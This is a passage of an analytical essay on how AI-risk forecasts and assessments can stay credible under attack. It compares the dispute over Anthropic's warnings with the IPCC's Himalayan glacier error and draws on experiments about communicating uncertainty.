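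By then Sacks had a different complaint. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he told CBS it made no sense to run an AI company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity", and that Amodei should explain how he would make it safe or step aside. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10% to 25%, so Sacks overstated Amodei's view. But the complaint has force even at 10%, because few people would accept an airline selling tickets for flights with that chance of crashing.

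The usual defence is that a less careful rival would take Anthropic's place. That is a forecast of what competitors would do, and it is convenient for everyone who makes it. Coxon seems to have believed it when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he left after about four months because he no longer did. The inconsistency Sacks describes is a good reason to question Anthropic's strategy, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is, because people who sincerely fear a danger can still talk themselves into adding to it.

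Huang and Amodei had also clashed over jobs. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. Huang said in Paris the next month that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He argued that companies that become more productive usually hire more people. He also accused Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

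This dispute is far easier to settle than any argument about extinction, because governments publish employment figures and Amodei's five-year forecast ends in 2030. LEAP's median expert, who expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then, is closer to Huang's view. That forecast could still be partly compatible with Amodei's. If entry-level posts make up a tenth of white-collar jobs, losing half of them would remove 5% of the total, which growth elsewhere could offset. An unemployment rate above 10% would be much harder to reconcile with the panel's forecast.

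### Who gains from which conclusion

Amuse on X's newsletter *Follow the Power*, which sides with Sacks, makes the most detailed attack on the people behind the September warnings. It claims that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that three professional campaigners shared his post within 15 minutes. It also says that a fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn recommended grants in 2025 of more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project, whose leader was one of the three campaigners, and $516,000 to Encode AI, where another worked. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

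The newsletter is partisan, and its figures need checking against the fund's own records. Much of what it describes is ordinary, since newspapers often interview people before an announcement and campaigners share news that supports their cause. It also acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. It makes a better point when it notes that Coxon revealed no hidden incident and that he answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners. His warning is best read as an informed forecast, though the press sometimes presented it as a disclosure.

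However, the newsletter lists Dustin Moskovitz among the investors in that 2021 round. He is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the adversarial collaboration. A small number of wealthy people have therefore financed both a leading AI company and a good deal of the research on whether AI is dangerous. AI Impacts has faced similar questions about its donors.

Interests rarely push in only one direction, as the table shows.

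| Who | Position | Interest that fits the position | Interest that pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Extinction estimates are unscientific | Slower development would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips | A disaster could bring much harsher rules |
| Trump administration | The fears are exaggerated | AI construction supplies a large share of economic growth | Many voters worried about jobs and data centres before the midterm elections |
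| Anthropic | Development should slow down | Strict rules may hurt weaker rivals more | Slower releases would cost revenue and let rivals catch up |
| LeCun | Fear of a takeover is overblown | Strict rules could restrict open models and new companies, including his own | Fear of language models could draw money to the alternative his company is developing |
| Tallinn | Pays for groups that warn about AI | The grants look wiser if the danger is real | He was an early investor in Anthropic |

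Share prices gave some direct evidence of these interests. According to CityNews, American stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because investors expected slower development to mean fewer chips and data centres. Trump was open about the stakes, writing, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" His opponents also had something to gain. Sacks argued that politicians had a reason to amplify fears of AI before an election, and the Democrat Rahm Emanuel used Amodei's essay to accuse Trump of falling asleep at the wheel.

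Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Warnings that its product was enormously powerful might attract investors, but admitting that it had no plan for controlling the product might put them off. Coxon had less to gain, since he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He was therefore unlikely to be trying to raise the company's value. The timing of his departure is good evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere forecast can still be wrong.

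### Why an interest does not settle the question

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. A neutral laboratory would issue a warning 90% of the time if the AI were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. The warning is nine times as likely if the AI is dangerous, so hearing it raises the official's odds to 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

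Now suppose the warning comes from a company that benefits from alarm, and that would warn 90% of the time if the AI were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe. Its warning multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5, which raises the official's estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the company would issue a warning whether or not the AI were dangerous, the official has learned nothing and should stay at 10% rather than drop to zero, because the company's interest doesn't make its warning evidence of safety. Likewise, a chipmaker's reassurance is weak evidence if it would have said the same about a dangerous technology, but that isn't evidence that the technology is dangerous.

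An interested party can regain some credibility by letting outsiders examine its evidence. Anthropic did this when it gave METR access to its internal data, and METR's finding that progress had sped up supports the direction of Amodei's and Hubinger's claims. But because of Anthropic's redactions, other researchers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further by placing independent government auditors inside the companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for emergencies.

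The White House had not commented formally on the bill by mid-September. By November, according to TVW, Trump had signed orders to limit state regulation and had chosen a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release. The agencies may therefore have better evidence than anyone else outside the companies about whether people could stop a dangerous system. The details of the framework Trump ordered in June were still classified in September. As long as the agencies' findings stay secret, the public can't check his assurance that everything will be fine.

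## Which practices keep an assessment credible under attack?

Climate scientists faced attacks on their evidence, motives and authority long before AI researchers did. The best-documented case began in 2007, when the IPCC published a paragraph that mistakenly predicted Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Three years later the press was calling the error "Glaciergate", and even some people who wanted action on climate change thought the IPCC's chairman should resign.

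### How a false date passed review

A close reader could have noticed that the paragraph contradicted itself. According to its first sentence, the Himalayan glaciers would probably vanish by 2035, but according to its second, their area would shrink by only 80% by then, from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley 2010), a letter to *Science* by four glacier researchers, put the true area of the Himalayan glaciers at about 33,000 square kilometres. The second sentence probably came from a 1996 paper that covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350.

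The IPCC cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation group. WWF had relied on a magazine story about an unpublished study, and the study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. Yale Climate Connections (2010) found that the IPCC's wording matched a different source, a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. A shared division error also pointed to that article. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, as the WWF report correctly stated. *Down to Earth* and the IPCC both gave 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121.

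Reviewers noticed some of the problems before publication. David Saltz wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors admitted they had missed this but left the text unchanged. Hayley Fowler pointed out that some glaciers in the western Himalayas seemed to be growing, and cited papers. The authors replied that they couldn't get them. When Japan's government questioned the stated probability, they added "likely" to one sentence. They answered eight comments by saying they had revised the text, but Yale Climate Connections found no change in five of those cases. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on another volume of the same assessment and later signed Cogley's letter, says he warned the IPCC in 2006.

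The IPCC's chapter on Asia drew 1,553 review comments and the whole assessment about 90,000, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies. The council faulted the authors for not considering the comments carefully, and the review editors, who oversee the process, for not making them do so. More reviewers would not have fixed this, because the IPCC's reviewers were already good enough and nobody insisted that the authors answer them.

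### The first response

In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the glaciologist V. K. Raina, whose research indicated that the glaciers would take more than 300 years to melt substantially. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science" (Carbon Brief, *Glaciergate*, 2011). The Independent reported that he also called the Indian minister's support for it "arrogant". *Science* questioned the 2035 date that month, and the BBC did so on 5 December (Common Dreams, 2010).

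In a formal response on 20 January 2010, the IPCC's leaders called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretted that the authors had not followed the panel's procedures (IPCC 2010). But they opened by defending the assessment's general conclusion about glaciers, and they neither said the date was wrong nor offered a better one. In February, readers could still download the original section with no warning attached.

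Pachauri had grounds to find fault with Raina's paper. Cogley criticised it too, for suggesting that the glaciers were responding to the climate of as long as 15,000 years ago. But the paper also contradicted a date in the IPCC's own report that nobody could support, and Pachauri, as the IPCC's chairman, could have had that date checked before attacking the people who disputed it.

### What the 2010 review changed

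In March 2010, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of the IPCC. The review committee heard from critics of the IPCC as well as insiders. John Christy, a climatologist who disputes some of the IPCC's main conclusions, told the committee that chapters sometimes left out views the lead authors disagreed with. The committee then recommended that authors document the range of views they had considered.

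The committee also wanted review editors to use their authority, authors to flag sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and governments to send written comments before meeting to approve a summary. Some authors had attached "high confidence" to claims that had little evidence or were too vague to refute. The committee therefore recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and stating whether each number came from measurements, models or expert judgement.

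At its October 2010 meeting, the IPCC agreed to adopt some of the recommendations immediately (IISD, 2010). By June 2012, according to its own list, it had revised its review procedures, issued new guidance on uncertainty, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a communications strategy. It had also adopted a protocol for handling errors in published reports, which the reviewers had discussed but not formally recommended. It refused to elect the head of its secretariat and kept the post appointed. The reviewers had also asked for an executive committee with three independent members. The IPCC set up a committee, but *IPCC Sabotages an Interacademy Recommendation* (2011), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of the panel, accused the IPCC of undermining that proposal.

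It is hard to tell how much the reforms helped. Carbon Brief reported in January 2011 that critics had searched the 938-page volume and found no other substantial error, but the IPCC wrote that volume before the reforms.

### Did the public stop trusting climate scientists?

Trust did fall, but probably not because of the glacier mistake. In November 2009 someone released more than a thousand emails between climate scientists, and critics claimed they showed that data had been manipulated. Several investigations found no support for this claim. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in Americans' belief in climate change and trust in scientists. The working-paper version dates the second survey to December 2009 and January 2010, so most people probably answered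 before the IPCC admitted its mistake. It also reports that trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on climate change.

Only about one American in ten could recall anything specific about the larger of the two scandals. In a June 2010 survey described in Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails, and 71% of those could recall no details.

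In regular surveys by Leiserowitz's team, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010, then recovered to 70% by September 2012. Web searches for sceptical phrases rose around both scandals and subsided within months, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming?* questions whether search data are a good guide to American opinion. None of these figures isolates the effect of the glacier error. The reforms may have restored confidence, or most people may never have noticed either the error or the reforms.

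### What climate science has and AI forecasting lacks

Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat by the 1860s, and scientists have recorded its concentration in the air continuously since 1958. Glaciologists have maps and retreat rates going back more than a century. These measurements let Cogley and his colleagues refute the 2035 date in a one-page letter. To meet that date, the glaciers would have had to melt 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had over the previous four decades. Nobody has comparable measurements with which to refute or defend an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI.

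The climate assessment's key findings also didn't depend on the paragraph. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reviewed the assessment's errors and concluded that they didn't affect the key findings, which rested on other evidence. If someone found a serious flaw in ESPAI, researchers could turn to LEAP and the XPT, but those are also collections of opinions. Good practice can show that an assessor collected and reported opinions honestly, but not that the opinions are right.

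AI forecasters do have one advantage, because many of their short-range predictions can be checked within months. A glaciologist in 2007 would have had to wait 28 years to see the IPCC's date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers proved wrong.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Assessors under attack may be tempted to sound more certain than they are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Four were conducted online with 4,249 people, and the fifth ran on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

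In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. A third saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another third also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest instead read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the groups' average ratings, where higher means more trust.

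| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect, while the verbal warning lowered trust in both the number and the writers. Across all four online experiments, the verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely changed trust in the source. A vague admission of uncertainty may sound like an excuse, whereas a range shows that someone has worked out how wrong the number could be.

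The fourth experiment used figures on migration, which divides the British public. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way everyone else did. On the BBC's site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, so a journalist who writes that AI has "an estimated 10% chance" of causing disaster tells readers very little about how uncertain the number is.

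*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. Individual reactions vary, however. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of environmental risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

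Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust when conflicting information emerges later. In a study published in 2022, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues described a new vaccine to British adults in either certain or uncertain terms, then gave them information that conflicted with the description. Trust fell further among people who had been given the certain version.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers is "fine" when talking to the public. That is fair for statistics about the present, but the experiments used only measurements, and a probability of extinction is a forecast based on opinion. The ranges were also mostly narrow. In the widest, 17,000 to 215,000 for a fall in unemployment, the top was about 13 times the bottom, while in ESPAI's 2024 wave the upper quartile was 25 times the lower.

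That widest range significantly lowered trust when people saw it alone, but not when it accompanied a central figure of 116,000, which is a small reason to print ESPAI's median next to its quartiles. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range in their second experiment, people hardly noticed, so readers who see "1% to 25%" may not realise that this is an enormous disagreement unless someone tells them.

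### What visible disagreement does to belief

Audiences tend to react worse to disagreement between experts than to a range around one estimate. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed 48 experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects on audiences or none, while disagreement between scientists tended to have negative effects. In a survey experiment published in 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policies.

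Losing confidence in a claim because experts disagree is a problem in climate science, where a few dissenters can make a well-supported finding look doubtful. With AI it may be the right reaction, because the disagreement is real and large. Someone who learns that LeCun and Hinton disagree should be less sure of either man's view. An organisation that reports both views will probably persuade fewer people than a campaigner who quotes one, and it has to accept that if its aim is to inform people.

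It is unclear how far these results apply to AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) varied which AI risks people read about, not whether they saw a range or a dissenting expert. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing one random group ESPAI's median alone, a second the median with its quartiles, and a third the median with a short dissent from a named scientist. They could then ask all three groups how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

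### Six practices and the attacks they answer

Critics often accuse surveyors of slanting their questions or hiding inconvenient answers. The best reply is to publish the questions, the data and any review comments. The InterAcademy Council could trace how the glacier error got through review only because the IPCC had kept a public record of every comment and reply. An outsider could correct LEAP's report because it included the questionnaire. The published material embarrassed both organisations. Openness works by exposing mistakes, so it may reduce an assessor's credibility in the short run.

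Forecasters are also accused of changing what counts as a correct prediction after the fact. Fixing the criteria in advance makes this much harder, as evidence from medicine suggests. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Researchers had to start registering their plans in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, but it seems likely that some of the earlier researchers had chosen their measure of success after seeing the results. The same concern applies to the AI Futures Project, which chose its own measures when it graded its scenario.

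Disclosing who paid for a study answers the accusation of concealment, but it doesn't make readers trust the study. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors thought less of a trial when they read that a drug company had funded it, however well designed it was. A forecasting group that lists its donors should expect a similar loss of credibility, and probably a larger one if a hostile newsletter publishes the list first.

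Including critics among the reviewers helps counter the complaint that like-minded people are approving each other's work. Christy's evidence to the InterAcademy Council led to a specific reform, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration both sides learned to summarise their opponents' arguments well. But the glacier case shows that a reviewer without power is easy to ignore. The council noted that the IPCC's review was not truly independent, because the people responsible for writing each volume also chose its review editors, and suggested that someone outside the writing team appoint them.

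Recording dissent, with names or at least numbers, makes it harder to accuse an assessor of inventing a consensus. Of the six practices, this one has the weakest evidence, and the experiments on disagreement suggest that it makes the main finding less persuasive. The main reason to record dissent is accuracy. It also lets readers see whether a critic objects to the whole assessment or to one step in it.

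An assessment can answer accusations of a cover-up by publishing dated corrections. In experiments published in 2021, Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues found that people trusted researchers more when the researchers criticised their own earlier work and planned to do better. Later accounts also need to report the correction accurately. Yale Climate Connections found no article on the glacier affair that covered all the relevant issues without a substantial error. Stanford University's account says the IPCC should have printed 2050, but Cogley's source gives 2350. Later writers are less likely to make mistakes when a correction states the old claim, the new one and the date of the change.

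The table compares four AI assessments on the practices for which there is a clear record.

| Assessment | What outsiders can check | Role of critics | How it shows disagreement | Corrections and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | All questions and anonymised data | Grace answers them in a public FAQ | Publishes the spread of answers | Recalculated its 2022 date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060 |
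| LEAP | Full questionnaire, with scored questions | Narayanan, who opposes using extinction forecasts in policy, is an adviser | Separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public | Corrected its 2030 scenario figures within weeks |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research that it cites | Outside reviewers comment, but the writers decide | In prose, without counts | Two updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions |
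| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 | Staff survey results, but not the full follow-up conversations | METR reviewed the related risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review | Gives the staff's first answers and says that five people later revised or clarified them | METR's review disclosed that one of the five never directly answered |

ESPAI and LEAP do well on openness, and both could go further by having a critic approve the wording of their main questions before anyone answers them. The International AI Safety Report would gain most from counting opinions. Anthropic could publish each reviewer's comment with its reply, as the IPCC does. Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of its evidence confidential, but readers could at least see which objections it had accepted.

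### The price in caution and delay

Review and negotiation can weaken a report as well as correct it. The IPCC's line-by-line approval meetings last several days and often run through the final night. The InterAcademy Council warned that the people with the most stamina, or the countries with the largest delegations, can have the most influence. Authors may also leave out a danger because they can't agree on its size. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, the part of the risk that worried many glaciologists most, because the authors thought the science was too uncertain to put a number on it.

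But negotiation doesn't always soften the message. The Dutch agency found that one of the 2007 summaries emphasized the harms of climate change more than the underlying report did, and that governments had agreed to this approach. An AI report that needed approval from the US, Chinese and EU governments might play down the risks those governments were taking but be blunt about the risks others were taking.

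Delay is the more serious drawback for AI, because a survey can be out of date before review ends. To save time without dropping review, the council proposed that review editors first pick out the most important objections. Authors would then answer those in detail, other substantive comments briefly, and editorial comments not at all. Assessors of AI risk could also release the survey figures first, with the dates of the responses, and publish the commentary after review.

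An assessment can be checked carefully and still be published quickly. The InterAcademy Council's committee first met in May 2010, sent a draft report to twelve outside experts in August, and published it on August 30. Two other scientists checked that the committee had dealt with every comment. ESPAI's 2024 results took 21 months to appear. A large survey needs data cleaning and analysis that an institutional review does not, but careful checking alone probably doesn't explain a gap that long.
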